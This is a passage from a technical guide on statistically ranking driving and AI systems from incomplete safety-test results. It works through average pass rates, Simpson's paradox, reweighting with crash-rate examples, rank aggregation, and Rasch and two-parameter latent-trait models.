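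E did better than F, and G did better than H, but the results cannot show whether E is safer than G. Scenarios 3 and 4 may be hard and G and H excellent, or the scenarios may be easy and the two systems mediocre. In a latent-trait model, the chance of passing depends on the gap between a system's latent safety score and the scenario's difficulty. Adding 2 to the scores of G and H and to the difficulties of scenarios 3 and 4 leaves the gap unchanged in every test that was run, so both sets of values fit the data equally well. The average pass rates rank E first at 80%, followed by G at 72.5%, F at 65% and H at 52.5%. That order is meaningful only if the two pairs of scenarios are equally hard, which nobody has tested.

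Software may rank the systems in a split table without any warning. Kang's fitting method, for example, assumes that safety scores and difficulties cluster around zero. On a split table, this assumption alone would determine how the two groups compare, by treating the groups and their tests as roughly alike. Minimum counts do not prevent a split. Kang requires at least two scenarios per system and three systems per scenario, but six systems could meet this rule if three ran only scenarios 1 and 2 and the other three ran only scenarios 3 and 4.

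Real test programmes can produce such splits. In the public-road part of the *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) from ASEAN NCAP, Southeast Asia's car assessment programme, each car takes either a highway test or an urban test, depending on its system. Each test has a maximum of 100 points. If no car takes both, we cannot tell from these scores alone whether 80 points on the highway are worth more than 80 in the city. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes an extreme case, a study by the AI evaluator METR in which 16 software developers worked on 246 issues. No two developers worked on the same issue, so the table falls into 16 separate pieces.

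A single added test can join two networks, but every comparison between systems in different networks then depends on that test. Suppose the testers run E in scenario 3 and it passes 13 of 20 trials. A Rasch model, in which scenarios differ only in difficulty, then ranks the systems G, H, E, F. If E had passed 17 trials, the order would have been E, G, F, H, with F ranked above H even though neither had run a new trial. Luck could easily produce either result, since a system with a true pass rate of 75% passes 13 or fewer of 20 trials 21% of the time and 17 or more 23% of the time.

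Besides chance, newer software in E's added trials or a particular weakness of E in scenario 3 could bias the position of G and H relative to both E and F. If E had passed all 20 trials, the result would have set no upper limit on how easy scenario 3 is for E, or therefore on how far E and F might be ahead of G and H. Linking the two pairs through several systems and scenarios reduces these risks, as do anchor scenarios, which every system runs.

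### The numbers to record

The evaluator should publish the coverage, the number of trials in each cell, the number of systems that ran each scenario, and the number of scenarios that each pair of systems shares. In the earlier invented table of Systems A to D, where coverage is 70%, every filled cell but one holds 20 trials. All four systems ran the daytime pedestrian scenario, three ran the braking car and the night-time pedestrian, and only two ran the cut-in and the cyclist. The numbers of shared scenarios are:

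| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | | 3 | 3 |
| C | | | 2 |

These counts can reveal weaknesses that coverage does not. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that pairs of benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common, and the largest group of models with scores on the same 13 benchmarks contained six. In the invented table, A's average pass rate is 15 points higher than C's, but the only scenario they share is the daytime pedestrian one, in which C passed 19 of 20 trials and A passed 18.

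## Ranking by average pass rate, and repairing the average

An evaluator with a checked results table can produce a first ranking in minutes by averaging each row. The evaluator may need no further statistics if every system ran every scenario, but has to repair or replace the average if some cells are empty.

### What the average estimates

Suppose a system ran k of the n scenarios on a list. Its average pass rate is

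(1/k) × Σ (passes in s ÷ trials in s)

where the sum covers only those k scenarios. If the system fails scenario s with probability pₛ, its expected pass rate there is 1 − pₛ, so the expected value of its average is

(1/k) × Σ (1 − pₛ)

Mean performance over the fixed list has the same form, except that its sum covers all n scenarios. If M stands for that mean performance, the expected average splits into two parts:

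M + (1/k) × Σ (1 − pₛ − M)

The second part is how much better the system does in the scenarios it ran than over the whole list. It is usually positive if the system ran mostly easy scenarios and negative if it ran mostly hard ones. The gap between two systems' averages therefore reflects differences in both their safety and the scenarios they ran, and the averages alone can't separate the two.

Kang gives an example in which the second part hides a large difference. One system has a latent safety score of 2.0 and runs only hard scenarios, of difficulty 1.0. The other has a score of −0.5 and runs only easy ones, of difficulty −1.5. Each system's score is one unit above the difficulty of its scenarios, so both have an expected pass rate of 73%. Under the same model, if both had run equal numbers of easy and hard scenarios, their averages would have been about 85% and 46%.

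In a complete table the second part is zero, so the average ranks the systems correctly, apart from chance error, if the evaluator defines "safer" as higher mean performance over this list. If the evaluator instead wants to rank systems by expected harm, even a complete table can give the wrong order, as it did for Systems P and Q.

Randomly missing scenarios do not systematically favour any system, but they still add noise. Suppose two equally safe systems each pass 95% of runs in five easy scenarios and 65% in five hard ones, and each is tested on its own random selection of five of the ten. A system tested on three easy scenarios has an expected average of 83%, compared with 77% for a system tested on two. The number of easy scenarios differs between the two systems about two times in three, and 19% of the time their expected averages differ by 12 points or more. Testing each system on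 more scenarios would reduce this error, and using the same random selection for both would remove it. Running extra trials of the scenarios already selected would not reduce it.

### Simpson's paradox

Uneven numbers of trials can make average pass rates misleading even when every system has run every scenario. For example, two new systems, again called A and B, might both have run one easy and one hard scenario.

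| System | Easy scenario | Hard scenario | Pooled pass rate | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19/20 (95%) | 56/80 (70%) | 75% | 82.5% |
| B | 72/80 (90%) | 12/20 (60%) | 84% | 75% |

A has the higher pass rate in both scenarios, yet its pooled rate is nine points lower because a pooled rate weights each scenario by its share of the system's runs. A did 80% of its runs in the hard scenario, so its pooled rate is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75. B did 80% of its runs in the easy one, so its pooled rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. The average pass rate weights the two scenarios equally for both systems, so it ranks A above B.

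Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Simpson's 1951 paper, although Pearson and Yule had described it about half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Early data showed a higher death rate among known cases in Italy than in China, but within every age group the rate was higher in China.

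A reversal can occur only if the systems have different mixes of easy and hard runs and their pass rates overlap. The rates overlap here because B's rate in the easy scenario exceeds A's in the hard one. If A's worst rate had been above B's best, no mix could have put B ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That result offers safety evaluators little reassurance, because test programmes do not assign runs at random, and a developer that avoids hard scenarios creates the difference in mix that makes a reversal possible.

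Equal weights stop working as soon as a cell is empty. If B had never run the hard scenario, its average would be 90%, and it would again rank above A.

### Why evaluators keep using averages

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default in many prominent sets of AI tests, despite years of criticism. The mean persists partly because it is easy to check and a testing body can announce the weights before the first run. A system's average also depends only on its own results, so it does not change when other systems join or leave the ranking. The US agency that rates hospitals replaced a latent-variable model with averages partly for such reasons.

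Critics object that averages combine scores whose improvements may not be comparable. This objection is weaker for pass rates, which share one scale. Critics also object that averages are sensitive to outliers, which matters for safety. If a system's average over 20 scenarios is two points below the leader's, its developer could close the gap by raising its pass rate on one scenario by 40 points, from 50% to 90%, without making the system safer in any other scenario.

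Gaps also change the weights that were set in advance, because an empty cell gives its scenario a weight of zero for that system and raises the weights of all the others. Each repair below removes some of the resulting error, but most lose at least one advantage of a plain average.

### Comparing only on shared scenarios

The most direct way to repair the average is to drop every scenario that some system did not run. The evaluator can instead keep every scenario and drop the systems with missing results. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a comparison of text-retrieval models, uses this "complete-model rule" and ranks only models with results for every expected task. The rule excluded no models from the study's main analysis because all 55 had run all 551 tasks.

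It costs much more in a table with many gaps. Suppose three systems ran 50 trials in each filled cell:

| System | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 94% | 84% | – | – | 89% |
| K | – | 88% | 68% | 48% | 68% |
| L | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 67.5% |

Ranked by average pass rate, the systems are in the order J, K, L. Scenario 2 is the only scenario that all three ran, and the order there is K, J, L. This comparison is fair, but it uses only three of the nine filled cells, and K leads J by just two passes, 44 to 42. Two equally safe systems would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time.

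More testing does not necessarily help, because two systems can each have thousands of results but share almost no test questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls such data unpaired and distinguishes it from sparse data, in which few models have any results for a given task.

The evaluator can salvage some data by comparing each pair of systems on the scenarios they share. K and L share three scenarios, and K leads by eight points in each. But pairwise comparisons may not form a ranking. If J beats K in the only scenario they share, K beats L in another, and L beats J in a third, each system is ahead of one rival and behind the other.

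Comparing systems only on shared scenarios keeps the arithmetic simple but loses the fixed weights. Nobody knows which scenarios will count until testing is over, and a new system with few results can shrink the shared set and change every system's score. A testing body can avoid both problems by naming anchor scenarios in advance.

### Reweighting to a fixed scenario mix

Reweighting applies one mix of scenarios to every system. The evaluator sorts the scenarios into groups, calculates each system's pass rate in each group, and combines the rates using shares chosen beforehand. If easy scenarios make up 90% of the chosen mix, A scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5% and B scores 87%. A is better in both groups, so it stays ahead under any common mix, whereas the order of P and Q depended on the exposure weights.

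Crash statistics show how large the correction can be. Tesla used to publish separate crash rates for cars driving on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and for cars using only active safety features such as emergency braking. The Autopilot rate was 43% lower on average between mid-2018 and early 2021. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, noted that about 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the other miles. He recalculated both rates for a mix with 28% freeway driving, the share in a large US driving study. After this adjustment, the Autopilot rate was 10% lower on average, and it was higher in two of the eleven quarters.

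Tesla had not published rates by road type, so Goodall had to infer them. In the US study, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways. For early 2021, Autopilot's overall rate of 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles then implies a freeway rate of

23.9 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 22.3

and a rate of 44.9 on other roads. The new mix gives 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6. The comparison rate barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those cars already drove a similar mix.

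The borrowed ratio is the weak point, because Autopilot might be unusually good or bad away from freeways. Only 7% of its miles were driven there, so the difference would barely affect the overall rate. The road shares are also uncertain, because they come from a study of 25 Teslas and a few other cars, much of it around Boston, that counted any road with a speed limit of at least 55 mph as a freeway. Goodall's result is good evidence that the 43% figure was misleading, but weaker evidence that the true figure was 10%.

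Reweighting can also enlarge a lead. Waymo's driverless cars do about four times as large a share of their driving overnight as human drivers do, according to the company's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated that people driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general driving population. Their Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, covered 127 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than this adjusted rate. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been roughly 69% to 75%.

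*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds road type, operating conditions and operational design domain to place and hour as factors that must match. Finer groups improve the match but leave more groups in which a system has no results.

The method fails when a system has no results in a group. If the evaluator drops that group and scales up the remaining weights, the system is again scored on a different mix of scenarios from the others. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, met a related problem in published scores for 354 versions of AI models on 148 benchmarks, where coverage was 10.3%. To stop near-duplicate benchmarks from counting several times, they made benchmarks with similar descriptions share their weight. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. But if four copies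 share one weight and a model has a score on only one of them, the ability they measure counts for a quarter of what it should. Lin and Lin therefore also tried calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it had scores. This restores the intended share only if the model has at least one result in the group.

Reweighting keeps all the advantages of a plain average if every system has results in every group. Once the evaluator fills in a missing result using a ratio from elsewhere, as Goodall did, the score also depends on how other vehicles performed.

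### Estimating an effect for each scenario

The evaluator can keep all the results by estimating how easy each scenario is and subtracting that from the pass rates. The additive model assumes that

pass rate = system effect + scenario effect + error

Least squares finds the system and scenario effects that minimise the sum of squared errors over the filled cells. A spreadsheet can do this in two alternating steps. The first subtracts the current system effects, initially zero, from the pass rates and averages each column to get the scenario effects. The second subtracts those scenario effects from the original pass rates and averages each row to get new system effects. The steps repeat until the effects barely change.

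In the table of J, K and L, J is four points above L in both scenarios they share, and K is eight points above L in all three of theirs. The model fits these results exactly and predicts 64% and 44% for J's empty cells and 98% for K's. The averages over all four scenarios are then 75.5% for K, 71.5% for J and 67.5% for L. K's lead over J is three points after one round and rises to four with further rounds. It starts too low because the Scenario 1 average includes L but not K, which makes J look better than it should.

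The method needs a connected table, and it assumes that a harder scenario lowers every system's pass rate by the same number of points. That can't hold near the top of the scale. If J and L had each scored four points higher in Scenario 1, the model would have predicted a pass rate of 102% for K. This is a serious flaw because safety tests often produce rates close to 100%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoid it by converting each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which stretches both ends of the scale. A step from 98% to 99% then counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. An additive model on this scale is close to a Rasch model. BenchPress adds a correction for models that do especially well on particular kinds of benchmark, and it predicts hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. That error is small enough for deciding whether a test is worth running, but larger than the gap between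 J and K.

Simple adjustments can work nearly as well as elaborate ones when the systems share enough tests. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks and checked how well an overall ranking from the rest predicted the order of models on the hidden ones. One method put each benchmark's scores on a standard scale and averaged them, and another fitted a separate response curve to each benchmark. For models with at least three scores on a core set of ten benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.827 for averaging and 0.839 for the fitted curves. When models needed only one core score to be included, the correlations were 0.765 and 0.802.

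*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated separate effects for AI models, tasks and scaffolds, along with their interactions. On six benchmarks, the adjusted rankings correlated at 0.85 or higher with the raw averages, so the adjustment changed the order only moderately. The raw average may be the better guide for a buyer who will use a particular model and scaffold together, because the adjustment removes the scaffold's contribution.

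With the additive model, the evaluator can set the final weights in advance, and outsiders can reproduce the calculation, though not from one system's row alone. However, a system's score no longer depends only on its own results. If L had done ten points worse in Scenarios 3 and 4, K's lead over J would have grown from 4 to 8.5 points, even though neither K's nor J's results had changed. The fit would have attributed part of L's poor results to harder scenarios, and K would have received credit for running them.

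### Combining rankings made scenario by scenario

Another approach is to rank the systems within each scenario and then combine the rankings, ignoring the size of the pass rates. A common rule is the Borda count, which gives a system one point for each system it outranks in each scenario. The rule needs a way to handle systems that were not tested in every scenario.

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, proposed one for language-processing systems. They average each system's points over every complete ranking that agrees with the observed order. In Scenario 1, J beat L and K is missing, so K could have come first, second or third. Over these three rankings, J averages 5/3 points, K 1 and L 1/3. Adding up all four scenarios gives K 6.3 points, J 4.7 and L 1, the same order as the additive model.

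To test the method, they deleted scores at random from four collections of language tests and compared each method's new ranking with its own ranking on the full data. With 5% to 40% of scores missing, the correlation between the two rankings was more than ten points higher for their method than for plain averages. This shows that their method is stable, but it doesn't show that its rankings are correct. Their tests also mixed measures with different scales, which hurts a plain average more than averaging only pass rates would.

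The method treats an absent system as middling, so it can rank a very good system too low. Suppose system A beats B and C in the only scenario it runs, with B second. B then beats C in three more scenarios. A gets 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 points and B gets 1 + 3 × 5/3 = 6, so B ranks first even though it lost to A in their only direct comparison.

Ranks also discard margins. A lead of 99% over 98% counts as much as one of 99% over 50%, although only the second is likely to matter. The testing body can still give each scenario equal weight in advance, and a reader can check a small table by hand. However, the scores depend heavily on which other systems are tested. If J beats K in three scenarios and K beats J in two, J wins by three points to two. If a third system is then added, and it comes last in J's three scenarios and between K and J in the other two, K leads by seven points to six, although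 neither J nor K has been tested again.

Later work supports using incomplete rankings instead of discarding them. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) found that the Borda count did best of the methods compared when 30% or 60% of the positions were missing, although another method did best on complete data. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) gives an example in which two of six AI models swap places depending on whether the rule drops an incomplete ranking or uses it.

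*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) instead combined partial rankings with a Plackett–Luce model. This model gives each system a strength, and a system's chance of coming first in any group is its strength divided by the group's total strength. The model estimates each strength only from comparisons that include the system, so an absent system no longer gets middling points. The drawback is that, unlike the other repairs, this one ranks systems by a score that cannot be observed directly.

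## Ranking with a latent-trait model

The additive model in the previous section corrected for difficult scenarios, but it could predict pass rates above 100%. Latent-trait models make a similar correction using a curve that stays between 0% and 100%. They describe each system by one number, its latent safety score, and each scenario by one or two numbers.

### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

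In the Rasch model, the chance that a system passes a trial of a scenario is

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's latent safety score, b is the scenario's difficulty, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the gap between θ and b matters:

| θ − b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(pass) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99.3% |

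The gap equals the log-odds of passing, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, or the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. A system that passes 88% of its trials has odds of 88 to 12, or 7.3, and the logarithm of 7.3 is 1.99. An evaluator can therefore turn pass rates into log-odds, add and subtract them, and turn the results back into pass rates.

The formula relies on the strong assumption that a system scoring one unit higher than another has 2.7 times the odds of passing in every scenario, easy or hard. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) compare it to the way thermometers should give the same reading at a given temperature, whatever liquid they contain.

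The two-parameter model (2PL) relaxes the assumption by giving each scenario a discrimination, a:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A scenario's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with θ. If a system improves from one unit below a scenario's difficulty to one unit above it, its chance of passing rises from 12% to 88% when a is 2, but only from 38% to 62% when a is 0.5. The 2PL becomes the Rasch model when a is 1 in every scenario.

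Neither model has a natural zero, because adding the same number to every score and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The evaluator has to choose one, for example by setting one system's score or the average of all scores to 0. *Item-response theory models*, part of the guide to the Bayesian statistics program Stan, instead uses prior distributions centred on 0, which make values near 0 more plausible in advance.

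The 2PL also needs a unit. Doubling every score and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged, so analysts usually fix the unit by assuming that the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The Rasch model already has a unit because its formula fixes the slope. In either model, scores from different analyses can be compared only if the analyses share a scale.

### A case solved by hand

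Suppose there are two scenarios, an easy one (E) and a hard one (H). System X ran only H, Y ran only E, and Z ran both.

| System | E | H | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 73% | 73% |
| Y | 73% | – | 73% |
| Z | 88% | 50% | 69% |

The averages tie X and Y and put Z last, even though Z did better than Y in the only scenario they share.

We fit the Rasch model with Z's score set to 0. Z passes half its trials in H, so H has a difficulty of 0. Z's log-odds of passing in E are 1.99, so E has a difficulty of −1.99, making H 1.99 units harder than E. X passes 73% of its trials in H, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.99, so X scores 0.99. Y has the same pass rate in E, so it scores 0.99 above E's difficulty, or −1.00. The model ranks X first, Z second and Y third, with gaps of about one unit.

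The model can now predict the missing pass rates. X's gap in E is 0.99 + 1.99, or about 2.99 using unrounded values, which gives a predicted pass rate of 95%. Y's gap in H is −1.00, which gives 27%. The averages over both scenarios would be 84% for X, 69% for Z and 50% for Y.

Additive adjustment ranks the systems in the same order, but it predicts a pass rate of 111% for X in E. Z's pass rate is 38 points higher in E than in H, and the additive model assumes the same difference for every system. On the logistic curve, the same difference in difficulty changes Y's pass rate by 46 points but X's by only 22, because X is already near the top of the curve.

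Both formulas give the same order. X beat Z in H and Z beat Y in E, so the order must be X, Z, Y if a higher score always means a higher chance of passing. The formula determines how far apart the systems are, and it also determines the order when a larger table contains conflicting results.

The comparison between X and Y depends entirely on Z's results. Because X and Y have the same pass rate, X's lead over Y equals the difference between Z's log-odds in the two scenarios. If Z had passed 73% of its trials in H, the lead would have shrunk from 1.99 to 1.00, and at 88% X and Y would have tied. If H takes place at night and Z has poor night vision, Z's failures will inflate the estimated difficulty of H and therefore X's score. This error would not show up in the fit, because the model has four free numbers (two scores and two difficulties) for four results and would match almost any results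 exactly.

### Fitting a larger table

Larger tables usually have more results than free numbers, so no set of scores and difficulties matches every cell. The usual solution is to choose the values that make the observed results most probable. For k passes in n trials, a cell contributes

k × log P + (n − k) × log(1 − P)

to the binomial log-likelihood, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the fit. The fitting program adds up these terms over the filled cells only. As Kang points out, nobody has to guess a value for an empty cell. The program doesn't count it as a failure or as an average result.

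Truong and Koyejo show a simple way to calculate the scores and difficulties. The program starts with them all at 0 and predicts the number of passes in each filled cell. If a system passed more trials than predicted, the program raises its score, and if systems passed a scenario less often than predicted, it raises that scenario's difficulty. It repeats these steps until the predicted and observed totals match for every row and column.

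Fitting the Rasch model in this way to the first results table, with its four systems and five scenarios, and setting B's score to 0 gives:

| System | Average pass rate | Latent safety score | Predicted average over all five scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80.0% | 0.43 | 87% |
| A | 95.0% | 0.24 | 85% |
| B | 82.0% | 0 | 82% |
| D | 76.0% | −0.91 | 69% |

C moves from third place to first. A falls to second because the model predicts that A would pass 76% of trials with a pedestrian at night and 63% with a cyclist behind a van, the two scenarios it never ran. But C's lead of 0.19 is far too small to be reliable, because A and C each ran only 20 trials per scenario.

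### What determines a system's rank

In the Rasch model, once the scenario difficulties are known, a system's results affect its score only through the total number of passes, regardless of which scenarios it passed. Truong and Koyejo prove this by writing out the likelihood, in which the total is the only part of the results that multiplies θ. The system's score is the value of θ at which the expected number of passes in the scenarios it ran equals the observed number.

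If every cell holds the same number of trials, a system with more passes always gets a higher score, so the Rasch model ranks systems exactly as their average pass rates do. If some scenarios have more trials than others, but the same number for every system, the model ranks systems by their pooled pass rates instead. An evaluator who wants scenarios to count equally must then weight the cells.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing flaws planted in real software. An agent passed if its repair blocked the attack and the software still worked. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the results were complete, and a Rasch model ranked the agents in the same order as their average pass rates, from 67.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.0% for GLM 5.3. Three of the agents had pass rates between 45.3% and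 45.6%, a difference of only three passes in 1,000 attempts, and fitting a model does not make their order more certain.

The model did add a common scale for agents and tasks. On the task of median difficulty, it predicted success rates of 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. It placed 66 tasks above the best agent's score, so even this agent would probably fail them more often than not. A testing body could use such a scale to check whether its scenarios are too easy for the systems it tests.

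In the 2PL, passes no longer count equally. If the difficulties and discriminations are known, a system's score depends on the sum of its passes, each weighted by the scenario's discrimination. The resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by average pass rate, even in a complete table. For example, if earlier tests gave a motorway merge a discrimination of 2 and a child running into the road a discrimination of 0.5, passing the merge adds four times as much to the weighted sum as passing the child scenario.

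| System | Merge | Child in the road | Average pass rate | Passes weighted by discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 16/20 | 10/20 | 65% | 2 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 37 |
| W | 12/20 | 18/20 | 75% | 2 × 12 + 0.5 × 18 = 33 |

W ranks first by average pass rate and under the Rasch model, but V ranks first under the 2PL. In the child scenario, V hit the child or otherwise failed in half its runs, while W failed in two of 20. Under the 2PL, a pass in that scenario counts a quarter as much as a pass in the merge because the scenario separates high-scoring systems from low-scoring ones less sharply.

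Some scenarios deserve a low weight. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the 2PL to tests of language models and found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. A driving scenario with a faulty pass criterion would also have low discrimination, since good systems would fail it almost as often as bad ones. But a scenario can also have low discrimination because it tests something the other scenarios don't, such as whether a car can detect a small child. The fitted value is low in both cases, so somebody has to inspect the scenario to find out which applies.

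The two models often produce nearly the same ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues chose the 2PL for their AI safety tests because prompts differed widely in discrimination, most of all in a set of biology questions relevant to bioweapons, where the standard deviation of the discriminations was 97% of their mean. The 2PL rankings were still close to those by simple pass rate. Their tests contained between 100 and 11,435 prompts, so any one prompt had little influence. In a driving comparison with only ten scenarios, a few large weights could easily decide the order.

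Statisticians disagree about what to do when discriminations differ. Followers of Rasch would remove the scenarios that do not fit, because they think those scenarios measure something else, while other specialists prefer a model that fits the data better, such as the 2PL. Neither approach suits safety testing well, because removing the child scenario would hide V's weakness completely and the 2PL would nearly hide it. To avoid this, the evaluator can report a dangerous scenario separately or treat it as a minimum requirement for entering the ranking.

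### Estimation methods and priors

Methods for fitting these models differ mainly in how they treat the systems' scores. Joint maximum likelihood, the procedure that produced the table for Systems A to D, estimates all scores and difficulties at once. It is easy to program but biased when each system has few results. With five scenarios and one trial per cell, it overestimates the differences in difficulty by roughly a quarter. Adding scenarios or repeating trials reduces the bias, but testing more systems does not remove it, because each new system adds another unknown score. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small in practice for tests with more than 100 items.

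Conditional maximum likelihood removes the scores from the calculation by fixing each system's total and using only how its passes are distributed over the scenarios. If a system passed three of five, for example, the method compares how likely each possible set of three was. This avoids the bias, but it works only for the Rasch model, where the total contains all the information in the results about the score.

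Marginal maximum likelihood works for both models. It assumes that the scores come from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. It then estimates the difficulties and discriminations by averaging the likelihood over that distribution. The assumption is more convincing for thousands of students taking an exam than for ten driving systems that happened to be available. Truong and Koyejo note that the "population" of AI models is likewise whichever models researchers chose to evaluate.

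Bayesian estimation assigns a prior distribution to every unknown and combines it with the likelihood. The full method gives a range of plausible values for each score, while a quicker version gives only the most probable set of values. Kang uses the quicker version, with normal priors centred on 0 for the scores, the difficulties and the logarithms of the discriminations. His method is joint estimation with priors, although he calls the objective a marginal likelihood. The formula contains a separate score for every system and does not average over the scores as a marginal likelihood would.

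Priors pull estimates towards the centre, most strongly where there is little data. Suppose all scenarios have a difficulty of 0 and the prior on scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system that passed five out of five trials gets a score of 1.2, while one that passed 90 out of 100 gets 2.0. Most evaluators would welcome this order, since five trials are weak evidence.

An evaluator can also estimate the difficulties once and reuse them. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their models to results from 102 language models, then kept the difficulties and discriminations fixed when they scored others. In a public ranking, fixing these values prevents a new system from changing the scores of those already on the list. The fixed values remain valid only as long as the scenarios and pass criteria stay the same.

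### Systems that pass everything

Maximum likelihood gives no finite score to a system with a perfect record. Suppose a system passes all 60 trials in scenarios of difficulty 0. The probability of this record is 5% if the system's score θ is 3, 67% if it is 5 and 95% if it is 7. The probability keeps rising with θ, so no finite score fits best. A system that fails every trial has no finite best score either, because lowering θ always makes its record more probable. This would be the case for the 15 models in Dongchedi's test that passed no highway scenario.

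Scenarios have the same problem. If every system passes a scenario every time, the scenario's difficulty has no finite estimate, and the scenario does not affect the ranking. In the table of Systems A to D, A and B passed every trial with the braking car. That scenario's difficulty has a finite estimate only because D, which ran it 100 times instead of 20, failed twice.

Software may stop at an arbitrary large number and report it as if it were an estimate. Adding a prior produces a finite score, but that score depends heavily on the prior. For the system with 60 passes, increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the score from 3.0 to 4.7 and lowers the predicted failure rate from 4.9% to 0.9%. The trials cannot show which prediction is right, because at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

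This matters more in safety testing than in education, where few students answer every question correctly. Good safety systems pass nearly everything, so the priors have the most influence on scores at the top of the ranking. The priors can still produce a sensible order. With the narrower prior, 60 passes in scenarios of difficulty −2 give a score of 1.6, compared with 3.0 for the same record in the harder scenarios. But the evaluator shouldn't publish the model's predicted failure rate for a system that has never failed. It is better to add harder scenarios, or to report such systems as tied and state how many trials each has passed.

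### Choosing between the models when there are few systems

With ten systems and 30 scenarios, the Rasch model has 39 free parameters to estimate and the 2PL has 68. The extra parameters, the scenario discriminations, are hard to estimate because each describes how the pass rate in one scenario changes from weaker systems to stronger ones. The program estimates that slope from one point per system that ran the scenario, so it has ten points at full coverage and only about five at 50% coverage.

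Suppose ten systems with a typical spread of scores each run a scenario of medium difficulty once, and the scenario's true discrimination is 1. By a rough calculation, the estimated discrimination would have a 95% range from below 0 to about 2.6, even if the systems' scores were known exactly. With 20 trials per system, the range would narrow to roughly 0.6 to 1.4, so one of two equally informative scenarios could still get 50% more weight than the other by chance. The estimates would be less precise for a scenario that nearly every system passes.

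Running more trials also can't correct for a system with an unusual strength. If one of the weaker systems has an excellent night camera, it flattens the estimated slope of every night scenario it runs, and repeating its trials only makes the estimate of that flatter slope more precise. Testing more systems would reduce its influence.

Simulations of educational tests support the same conclusion. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* reports typical errors of about 0.3 in each discrimination with 100 test-takers and six questions, for models that also estimated guessing. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, doubling the number of test-takers raised the correlation between true and estimated discriminations by 0.11, about twice as much as doubling the length of the test. Driving evaluators can add scenarios fairly easily but cannot create another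 hundred independent driving systems.

The X, Y and Z example has no unique solution under the 2PL without priors, because it has four results and five free parameters. If E has a discrimination of 1, the model can fit the table perfectly with H's discrimination at either 2 or 0.5, but X leads Z by 0.5 in the first case and by 2.0 in the second.

The Rasch model is the safer choice for most comparisons of driving systems because it has fewer parameters to estimate, and a poorly estimated slope cannot reduce a dangerous scenario's weight. If scenarios differ in discrimination, however, the model will mispredict some empty cells and may misorder systems tested in different scenarios. The 2PL is easier to justify when there are dozens of systems and many trials per cell.

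A compromise is to fit the 2PL with a narrow prior around a discrimination of 1, so that a scenario departs from the Rasch model only if the evidence is strong. The prior that Truong and Koyejo describe as standard is fairly loose for this purpose, since it allows discriminations from about 0.4 to 2.7. Fitting both models is worthwhile whichever one the evaluator prefers. If two systems change places between the two rankings, the evaluator can find the scenarios responsible and decide whether their weights are justified.

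### Graded results and continuous scores

Pass/fail scoring gives the same result to a car that stops ten metres from a pedestrian and one that stops ten centimetres away. Models for graded results instead use ordered categories, such as a collision, a near miss and a clean run, but they must estimate a separate threshold for each step between categories. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters*, a simulation study of a graded model with several traits, found that accuracy was still improving considerably between 500 and 1,000 test-takers. With a handful of systems, the data can probably support two or three categories at most.

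Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapted the Rasch approach to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They needed it for AI-written summaries and translations, but the share of impact speed that a car removes by braking has the same form. The expected score, μ, follows the Rasch curve, and individual scores vary around it with a variance of

k × μ × (1 − μ)

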